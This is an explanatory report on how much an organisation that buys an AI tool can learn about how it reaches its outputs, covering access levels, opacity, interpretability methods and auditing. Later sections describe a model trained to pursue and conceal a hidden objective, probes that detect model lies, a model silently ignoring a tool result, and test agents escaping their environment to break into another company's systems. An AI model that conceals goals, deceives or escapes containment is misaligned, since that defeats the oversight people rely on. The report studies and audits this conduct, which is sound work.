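# What organisations can and cannot know about how a bought AI tool reaches its outputs

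## What does it mean to know how an AI tool reaches its outputs?

An AI tool is a software product that uses a trained model to turn inputs such as letters, X-rays or loan applications into outputs such as scores, categories or paragraphs of text. Many organisations buy these tools. They can see what goes in and what comes out, but much less of what happens in between, partly because suppliers withhold information and partly because nobody, including the suppliers, fully understands how large models compute their outputs.

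In this report, the operator is the organisation that uses an AI tool made by someone else (the EU's AI Act calls it the deployer). The vendor sells the finished tool. The model provider trained the model inside it, and may be the same company as the vendor.

A hypothetical housing association receives repair requests through a web form and has bought a tool that gives each one an urgency score from 0 to 100, with a one-sentence reason. Staff book contractors in order of score. The vendor is a small software company that never trained a model of its own. Its product sends each request over the internet to another company's large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. One evening a tenant writes that water is dripping through the kitchen ceiling next to the light. The tool returns a score of 35 and the reason "slow leak, no immediate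 hazard". The job waits nine days, and the tenant asks why.

### The layers of a bought tool

The vendor's software always adds other text to the tenant's message, sends the combined text to the language model, and processes the model's output. The tenant's two lines may be the shortest part of the text the model receives.

| Layer | What it does in the repair tool | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
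| Interface | Collects the message, adds the address, shows staff the score | Vendor, with some settings left to the association |
| Visible instructions | The association's own rules, typed into a settings page, such as "no heating in winter is urgent" | Association |
| Hidden instructions | A standing text (the system prompt) that goes in front of every request and sets out how to score it | Vendor; the model provider may add its own |
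| Retrieved documents | Passages that a search picks from the repairs policy and from earlier jobs at the address | The association owns the documents, the vendor runs the search |
| Model | Computes the score and the reason from the assembled text | Model provider |
| Filters | Rules before or after the model, for instance one that lifts any mention of gas to 100 | Vendor and model provider |

A score of 35 could come from any of these layers. The form may have cut the message off before the words "next to the light". The search may have turned up a closed job for the same ceiling, leading the model to treat the leak as already repaired. Or the vendor's hidden instructions may reserve scores above 80 for gas and fire. In each case the model responded appropriately to its input, so studying the model would not uncover the fault.

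*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case with a similar range of possible causes to show how the conclusions an investigator can draw from the same incident depend on what they can access. A financial advice firm deploys a third-party assistant, which over several weeks starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The possible causes are tampered training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, an instruction hidden in the input, a model update, and a weakness in the checks on transactions. No single company controls all of those parts.

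### Five questions in one

"How does it work?" runs together at least five questions, and they need different evidence.

1. What did the tool do in this case? A log answers this, provided it holds the full text that went to the model, the documents retrieved, the instructions in force, the version of the model and the output.
2. What does the tool usually do? Evidence comes from many cases at once: a few hundred past requests whose true urgency the repairs team knows, or running statistics on live scores.
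3. What change of input would have changed the output? Controlled comparison answers this. Someone submits the same message with one detail altered, several times over, and compares the scores.
4. Which internal computation produced the output? This takes the weights (the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model computes) and the activations (the numbers the model computes while handling one input), together with experiments that alter them and record what happens to the output.
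5. Why did training produce that computation? The evidence is the training data, the records of the training run and, in principle, fresh runs with some of the data left out. The result of training also depends on random starting values and on the order in which the examples arrived, so even a company that holds all the material can't simply read the answer off.

An organisation can have a good answer to one of these questions and none to another. If the association has tested the tool on 500 old requests, it knows a good deal about what the tool usually does, but it may still have no idea which computation turns a sentence about a ceiling into a number. Problems arise when people treat evidence for one question as an answer to another. A vendor's statement that its tool agrees with human surveyors 94% of the time describes the tool's usual behaviour. It doesn't explain why the request from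 the tenant with the leak scored 35, or show whether that request was among the other 6%. The tenant wants to know what happened to their message and what they could have written to get a plumber sooner, and probably has little interest in activations.

Official definitions of explainability don't settle which question is meant. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation published by the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition. US regulators define the term by how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD starts from what the people affected need in order to understand a result. A supplier could meet the OECD's standard with a clear letter to the tenant and still be unable to explain the model's internal computation.

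### Faithful and plausible explanations

The tool did give a reason, "slow leak, no immediate hazard". An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. This reason is plausible, since slow leaks are generally less urgent than fast ones, but its plausibility is no evidence that the slowness of the leak contributed to the 35.

The association can partly test whether it did. If the reason is faithful, changing "dripping" to "pouring" should raise the score. If the score stays at 35 over repeated tries, that counts against the reason but doesn't quite refute it, because some other feature of the message might be enough by itself to keep the score down. If the score rises, the association has learned that the speed of the leak affects the output, but the closed job from the document store could still account for most of the result.

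Technical methods of explanation have the same weakness. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that the methods now used for complex models can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. An operator that accepts a plausible but unfaithful explanation is in some ways worse off than one with no explanation, because it will stop looking and may repeat the explanation to the tenant as fact.

### Three levels of access

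The questions an organisation can pursue depend on how much access it has to the tool. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort access into three levels. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and behaviour visible from outside. Grey-box access adds the deployment's logs, the instructions in force, the document store and records of any actions the system took. White-box access adds the model's weights, the training data and the process that produced them.

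Black-box access is enough to study what a tool usually does and which changes to the input alter its output. Organisations generally need grey-box access to establish what happened in a particular case, because without the assembled text nobody can tell whether the words "next to the light" reached the model. The questions about internal computation and training require white-box access, which doesn't guarantee an answer.

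Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the typical holder of grey-box access as an enterprise that deploys a third-party model, and they call this the most common position in practice. They offer no count to support that, but it fits how companies buy language models. It fits the housing association less well, because the vendor of the repair tool deploys the third-party model and so holds the hidden instructions and the full logs. The association holds its own policy documents, the tenants' messages and the scores. Unless the contract gives it more, its access is close to black-box. Users of closed products, bought ready-made and run on the vendor's computers, are often in this position.

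The levels describe what a party can access, whatever its role, and in practice access is partial. An investigator may have logs without the system prompt, or weights without the training data. It is therefore more useful for an operator to list the items it can obtain than to only label itself "grey-box". The operator can also use the list to see what to ask for when the contract comes up for renewal.

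### Why the same input can give different outputs

Suppose the association submits the leak message again the next morning and gets 70. Nothing need have gone wrong. A language model doesn't compute one answer. It computes a probability for every candidate for the next piece of text, and the software around it then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If candidate *i* has the raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

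exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the vendor usually chooses. At a high temperature the unlikely candidates get more of a chance. Close to zero, the top candidate almost always wins. If the model gives "35" a probability of 0.6 and "70" a probability of 0.4, two identical requests will get different scores 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

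Lowering the temperature removes most of that variation, but other causes remain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list three besides the random draw: changing document stores, hidden routing (the provider sends some requests to a different model without telling anyone) and provider updates. The association may change the document store itself, by uploading a new repairs policy or just closing a job, but it does not see routing or updates happen. After a silent update, which is one that operators are not told about, the previous version of the tool may no longer be available to test.

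Not every AI tool behaves this way. A fixed statistical formula that scores loan applicants gives the same score for the same application until someone changes the formula. A single rerun of a language model is weak evidence, because the model could repeat its score of 35 by chance or return a 70 without anybody having changed it. Only a log from the time can establish what the tool did that evening. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, concludes from such cases that nobody can critically assess a result that nobody can understand, explain or reproduce.

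### Where the opacity comes from

People may call a tool "a black box" for several different reasons. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) separated three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the people who hold it can't read it. The third comes from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate.

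All three are present in the repair tool, and they call for different remedies. The vendor chooses to keep its instructions secret, and a contract can change that. The association can ask to read them, perhaps under a confidentiality clause, and can make full logs a condition of purchase. A large landlord will get further than a small one because it has more bargaining power. But the vendor can't hand over the model provider's training data, because it doesn't have them.

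An organisation can fix a lack of expertise with money and skilled people. If the association already receives a monthly log file that nobody on the staff can interpret, it needs an analyst or a few days of a consultant's time, and further disclosure from the vendor will not help.

Opacity that comes from the nature of the model is harder to remove. Size alone can cause it. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (does the message mention gas? does it mention water near electrics?), and with five questions anyone can follow it from top to bottom. With a million questions, each step is just as simple, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. A large language model has billions of weights, and no single weight stands for anything a person could name. Even if the association hired the best engineers available and obtained every document the provider has, it still could not follow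 the computation behind the 35. It could avoid the problem by choosing a simpler tool with rules short enough to read, but it would have to find out whether that tool handles tenants' free text well enough.

A vendor that calls its AI a "black box" may mean that it won't disclose how the tool reaches its outputs, or that nobody knows. It is useful to ask which, because an organisation can negotiate over disclosure but can only record and plan around what nobody knows. Vendors have an obvious reason to say that nobody knows when they are unwilling to disclose the information.

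### What firms report about their own understanding

The best figures on how well operators think they understand their AI tools come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, surveyed 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. They asked how well each firm understood the AI technologies in its operations, whether built in-house or bought. About 100 firms (85% of respondents) used AI or planned to within three years. Of these, 46% reported "partial understanding" and 34%, or about 34 firms, reported "complete understanding". The report attributes the lack of complete understanding largely to third-party models, which firms said they understood less completely than models they had developed themselves.

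The fourth edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026. It drew responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Third-party products made up 39% of reported AI systems, compared with 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, compared with 35%. The regulators cautioned that changes in the survey's respondents and scope limit direct comparison. According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, while 77% reported deep knowledge of their internally developed ones. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Limited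 transparency was named as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI by 34% of respondents.

The firms were describing themselves, and the 2024 report mentions no check on their answers. "Complete understanding" could mean that a firm knows its error rates, or that it can account for individual decisions. For a large language model, it can hardly mean that the firm knows which internal computation produced an output. The claim was more plausible in 2024 than it sounds now, because language models were a small part of what firms were describing. The most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for 17%. By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems.

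The difference between firms' answers for bought and in-house systems is more reliable than either percentage alone, because a firm presumably means much the same by "deep knowledge" in both answers. Vendor secrecy could explain the gap, but so could a habit of building simple models in-house and buying complicated ones, and the published percentages can't separate the two explanations. The percentages also don't carry over easily to other sectors. Banks have long had to validate their models and employ people to do it. A housing association usually has no such staff, so its answer to the same question would be less well informed, whether it claimed more knowledge or less.

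## Do the people who can look inside a model understand it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the weights of the models they train, can record every activation, and have the training data and the engineers who prepared it. No supplier withholds information from them, so whatever they can't explain about their own models is a gap in the science.

Even the people who can look inside a model do not understand much of how it works. In late 2025 Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes its research, introduced large language models with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers at rival companies agree that much is unsolved. Staff of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt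 to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Researchers in the field can now often identify what a model represents at some point in its computation, but they can less often show how those representations combine into an output.

### Splitting activations into features

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has its own list of numbers, called activations, often several thousand long. The small units that compute these activations, called neurons, are hard to interpret one at a time because many of them respond to things with nothing obvious in common. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons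 in overlapping patterns.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap.

1. They run a large body of text through the model and record the activations *h* at one layer.
2. An encoder turns each *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f* = max(0, *W<sub>e</sub>h* + *b<sub>e</sub>*). Most of the strengths come out as zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original from the features that remain: *ĥ* = *W<sub>d</sub>f* + *b<sub>d</sub>*.
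4. Training adjusts both parts to make ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ<sub>i</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>* as small as possible. The squared term penalises a bad copy and the sum penalises the use of many features at once, with *λ* setting the balance.
5. A person or another model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives it a label.

If someone did this to the model in the repair tool, the leak message might activate features for dripping water, ceilings and household lighting. If a feature for electrical danger stayed at zero, that would be a clue to why the score was low.

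In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. By May 2024 Anthropic had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use.

The features leave a lot out, however. One way to measure how much is to replace a model's real activations with the ones rebuilt from the features and see how much worse it performs. Bushnaq (2024), an interpretability researcher, estimated in a series of forum notes, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that this usually degrades a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is rough, since it extrapolates from general curves of performance against computing power, and it concerns the autoencoders of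 two years ago. Still, it shows why a list of labelled features can seem more complete than it is, because the model also uses the part of its activations that the autoencoder failed to copy, which has no labels.

### Tracing a path from input to output

Even a complete list of features would describe only one layer at one moment. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, links features into a path from the prompt to the response.

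Researchers first train replacement parts, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, that imitate the model's layers but compute with features. They run a single prompt through this stand-in and record which features are active at each token. Then they use gradients (the rates at which one number changes as another does) to estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of weighted arrows from input to output, which they prune to the strongest arrows. Finally, they suppress or boost some of the graph's features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

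In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The attribution graph showed that the model had already computed a feature for "ends in 91" while reading the question. This feature outweighed the one for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result, so the model largely disregarded the tool. Anthropic's researchers have also used attribution graphs to find a model choosing a rhyme word before it starts the line, and doing arithmetic by a different method from the one it describes when asked.

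Those examples are the successes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The Anthropic researchers had unlimited access to a model their own company had trained, and they chose the prompts themselves. Each graph also explains only one response to one prompt, so even with a good graph for the leak in the kitchen, the housing association would learn little about how the tool ranks broken boilers.

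### Turning activations into text

Interpreting features and graphs takes training. Several newer tools put the contents of an activation directly into words. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

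The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues goes further and produces whole paragraphs. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, on the reasoning that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of what was in it. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

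1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation and E is the mean over many examples. A value of 0 means the copy is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation was missing from the text.

The method has helped to solve at least one real puzzle. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, and before any plausible cue in the message. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. When they replaced "rabbit"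 with "mouse" in the description of a half-written couplet and added the resulting difference to the activations, the rhyme changed about half the time.

The descriptions also contain false statements, at a substantial rate that did not fall with more training. One description attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them. Such an error is easy to catch by checking the text, but nobody can check a statement about the model's reasoning in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to what recurs over neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

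The way the verbaliser is trained is a further reason for caution. Before the main training, the researchers train it on summaries by another Claude model, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A tool that starts from plausible guesses about a model's thinking will presumably keep producing plausible text, even when the activation holds something hard to put into words.

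### What the researchers now aim for

The two best-known interpretability teams have both stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team did so first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with progress measured by experiment. In a talk given the day after the paper, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the team now tests its ideas on measurable tasks with current models.

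Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult and partly because the need is urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text are liable to miss more. Anthropic now runs monitors on its own models using tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

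Tools for looking inside a model are far from routine use. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the episode, searched their 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Part of the reason is lack of access, since the investigators couldn't even send new queries to the main model involved. But Henry also quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps.

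### The dispute over legible neurons

Some researchers think the original goal is still within reach. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover some of the examples he now reinterprets. The neuron that responded to cats and cars turns out to respond to a V shape that both have. When he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in model size or training data.

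For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download). He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes much of what used to look like arbitrary mixing to neurons developing new uses from old ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

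Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation.

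Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can name. To explain an output, somebody would also have to know how an enormous number of those neurons act on one another. Even if a researcher labelled every neuron in the repair tool's model, the association would still not know why the message got 35.

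*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, provided more systematic evidence in November from another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main processing blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role. Using short written descriptions of neurons, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage.

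These results support Cammarata on the main point, with some reservations. The 95% is for distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is fairly easy when the neuron responds to, say, Colorado. Bushnaq's complaint about sparse autoencoders, that small rises in error can hide a large loss of ability, could also apply to the 2.9% rise here. And Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

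Researchers outside Goodfire have also found partial support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done on an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, so the knowledge can be read but is spread across many neurons. More importantly for operators, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out in a forum reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on closed models, whose designs are not public.

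### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the day. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research. Researchers have applied feature attribution, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still got plausible explanations.

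A small demonstration in the paper feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. It compares dozens of measurements of the model's activations with whether each review was positive or negative. Some correlate "significantly", but chance is enough to produce this. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 tests on noise should produce about ten significant results, and a standard statistical correction removes most of them.

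In the demonstration, a probe (a small classifier trained on the random network's activations) could also tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" remain distinguishable. The probe had found information in the activations, but the network was not computing anything about sentiment. A trained model's activations can also contain information that doesn't affect its output. If a consultant showed that the repair tool's activations contain the word "light", that would not establish that the word influenced the score.

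The paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network as a control, and reporting only results that exceed the control's. For probes, this removes some false findings and shrinks many others. Even with controls, several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well, which the paper describes as the deeper problem. This happens in two ways.

Underspecification means that there are too few observations to choose between mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism lowers the score of any message that contains "dripping", and another lowers the score of any leak report that doesn't say how much water is leaking. If every report of a dripping tap in the association's 500 old requests also left out the quantity, both mechanisms predict all 500 scores correctly. Their predictions differ when a tenant writes that water is dripping at a bucket an hour, because only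 the first mechanism lowers that message's score.

Overdetermination is a property of the network itself, because large networks contain redundant pathways, each enough to produce the same output. In the repair tool's model, one pathway to 35 might start from "slow leak" and another from the closed job at the same address. A researcher who switches off the first would see no change and conclude that it played no part. Another could activate each pathway alone, get 35 both times, and publish either as the mechanism. More data of the same kind won't settle the matter. Researchers need more targeted experiments, such as switching off both pathways together, and they will only try that if they suspect the second pathway exists.

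Even with full access to a model, an explanation of how it reaches its outputs is an inference that can be wrong. An operator that receives such an explanation from a vendor can reasonably ask what results the same method gave on a randomised network, and which rival explanations the vendor tested.

### What inside access adds

Incomplete understanding of a model can still be useful. Marks and colleagues showed this in an auditing game at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams that did not know the objective tried to find it. The teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team with only API access, which could send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

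To give the model its objective, the researchers first added documents to its training data about an invented academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, which listed 52 biases in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training). They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor. To win, an auditor had to find the common cause of such habits.

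That comparison did not separate access to the weights from access to the training data, and later work suggests that much of the auditors' success came from the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI agent as the auditor. When the agent could search the portion of the data that held the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent without training data found the objective 12–15% of the time with the activation-to-text tool and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. That is a real improvement, but at least 85% of attempts with the tool still failed, even though the objective had been planted for auditors to find.

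A single game can't show how much access an auditor needs in general. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this more systematically. Their simulated auditor was a probe trained on labelled examples. They varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times. The tasks were these:

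- estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, |E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0]|;
- detect manipulation, in which a developer passes off the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's query;
- detect lies by a language model, mostly cases where its instructions told it to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right.

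The measure for manipulation and lies is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries or examples | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
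| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC starts at 0.50; the raw score adds 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The hidden layer nearest the output adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds 0.035 at most |

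The fairness result helps operators. A fairness gap is a difference in outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs hardly needs anything else. If the housing association wants to know whether the tool gives lower scores to tenants who write in poor English, it should focus on collecting more requests, because seeing the model's activations would add little.

Manipulation is the opposite case. A yes-or-no answer contains no trace of the input that produced it, so the probe could do no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Activations do contain such a trace, and many layers of them would be harder for a developer to fake than a single answer.

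Lie detection falls in between. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 examples but no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one hidden layer. These figures are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On other kinds, the average for probes with maximum data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model picks a wrong answer after the user has stated a harmful intention, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more examples often made results on other kinds of lie worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one situation rather than lying in general. A lie detector that scores 98% on the vendor's own test may therefore fail on the customer's data.

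The experiments have limits. The small classifiers each took five input variables. Trained probes are only one way to audit a model, and another method might do better with the same access. The probes also learned from examples labelled as lies, which real auditors seldom have.

The results nevertheless help with an older debate. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Cen, who also worked on the new experiments, had argued that it is the necessary minimum. Both can be right, because an auditor can hardly audit a system without querying it, but will miss some things if querying is all it can do. The practical disagreement is over what auditors should demand when companies resist deeper access because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues answer that it depends on the question. In their view, an auditor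 can accept more queries where these can replace deeper access, but should insist on access to the internals where they can't, as with manipulation.

### Running an open-weight model in-house

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need a provider's permission to examine the model's internals. It has the weights and can record any activation. It can keep the exact version that produced a disputed output, and nobody can update the model without its knowledge. But it usually lacks the training data, which was the most useful thing to have in the auditing game.

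Some interpretability tools for open-weight models are free. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made tools that turn activations into text for several popular open models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons of open-weight models to detect harmful text, with no extra training. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that somebody had trained further. Such behaviours are a reasonable concern for an organisation that downloads a modified model from the internet.

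A more modest use would be to monitor for one known kind of error. If the repair tool ran on an open-weight model, a data scientist could train a probe on the activations from a few thousand old requests that surveyors had marked as emergencies or not. The probe would then flag any new message whose activations resembled those from emergencies but whose score came out low. It would need little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Before anyone relied on the probe, the data scientist would have to test it on requests from another season or estate, because the lie detectors transferred so badly. They would also have to compare it with a simple classifier that reads only the tenant's words, to check whether using the activations improved the results.

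The more ambitious tools need much more computing power. The main training of an activation-to-text tool for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, took 36 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The tool then writes around 500 tokens to describe each activation. Describing every token of a 30-token message from a tenant would produce about 15,000 tokens of text, some of it false, and somebody would have to know how to read it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

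The operator would therefore need people who can host a large model, extract its activations, label data, design controls and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. A bank may already employ such people. The housing association would have to hire a consultant, and it would depend on the consultant's account of the model much as it now depends on the vendor's.

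## What do the vendor and the model provider let an operator see?

An operator that doesn't run its own model relies on what the vendor and the model provider pass on, which depends mostly on how it buys the tool. If the housing association had hired a programmer to build its repair tool with a model rented by the request, the programmer's code would exchange text with the model provider through an API, an interface between programs, and the association could save all the text sent and received. Because the association bought the tool from a vendor instead, the vendor's code makes the exchange and the vendor holds any such records.

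### What passes through an API

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a field-by-field reference for one of the company's interfaces, shows how much such a record can contain. Each request is a list of messages labelled as the developer's instructions, the user's text, the model's earlier replies or results from other software. If the association's code had searched the repairs policy and added three paragraphs to the request, the saved request would contain those paragraphs but not the ones the search left out, which only a log of the search could show.

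A model can also request actions from other software, such as looking up earlier jobs at an address. Developers call this a tool call, where the "tool" is the other software, not the bought product. The model outputs a function's name and the values to give it, and the code that called the model runs the function and returns the result. OpenAI warns that the model may make up parameters that the function doesn't have, so a useful record contains both the model's request and the result.

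The reply includes some details of how the model produced it, such as the time, the model's name, the number of tokens and the reason the text stopped. The reason "length" means the reply hit a size limit, and "content_filter" means OpenAI's filters removed something, though the field doesn't identify which rule applied. Developers can separately request moderation scores, which show how strongly the input and output matched various categories of harmful content.

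An operator that calls the API itself can collect any of the eight kinds of record in the table below that the provider offers. An operator using bought software usually has to ask the vendor for most of them.

| Record | Who holds it in bought software | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The operator has the tenant's message; the vendor has the full text it sent to the model | What the model had to work with | Anything the model provider added |
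| Own instructions | The operator, through the settings page | The rules in force, if somebody kept the old versions | How the vendor combined them with its hidden instructions |
| Retrieved documents | The operator has the documents; the vendor has the record of which passages the search picked | The background the model received | Whether the model used it |
| Tool-call records | Vendor | What the model asked other software to do, and the result | Why the model asked |
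| Outputs | The operator has the final score and reason; the vendor may have the model's original reply | What staff acted on | Changes made by filters after the model replied |
| Token probabilities | Vendor, if the provider offers them and the vendor asked | How close another answer came | Why, and whether the answer was right |
| Reasoning summaries | Vendor, if it asked | A short account of the text the model wrote before answering | The text itself |
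| Version labels | The vendor has the model's name; the operator may see only the product's version number | Which release answered | Changes under an unchanged name |

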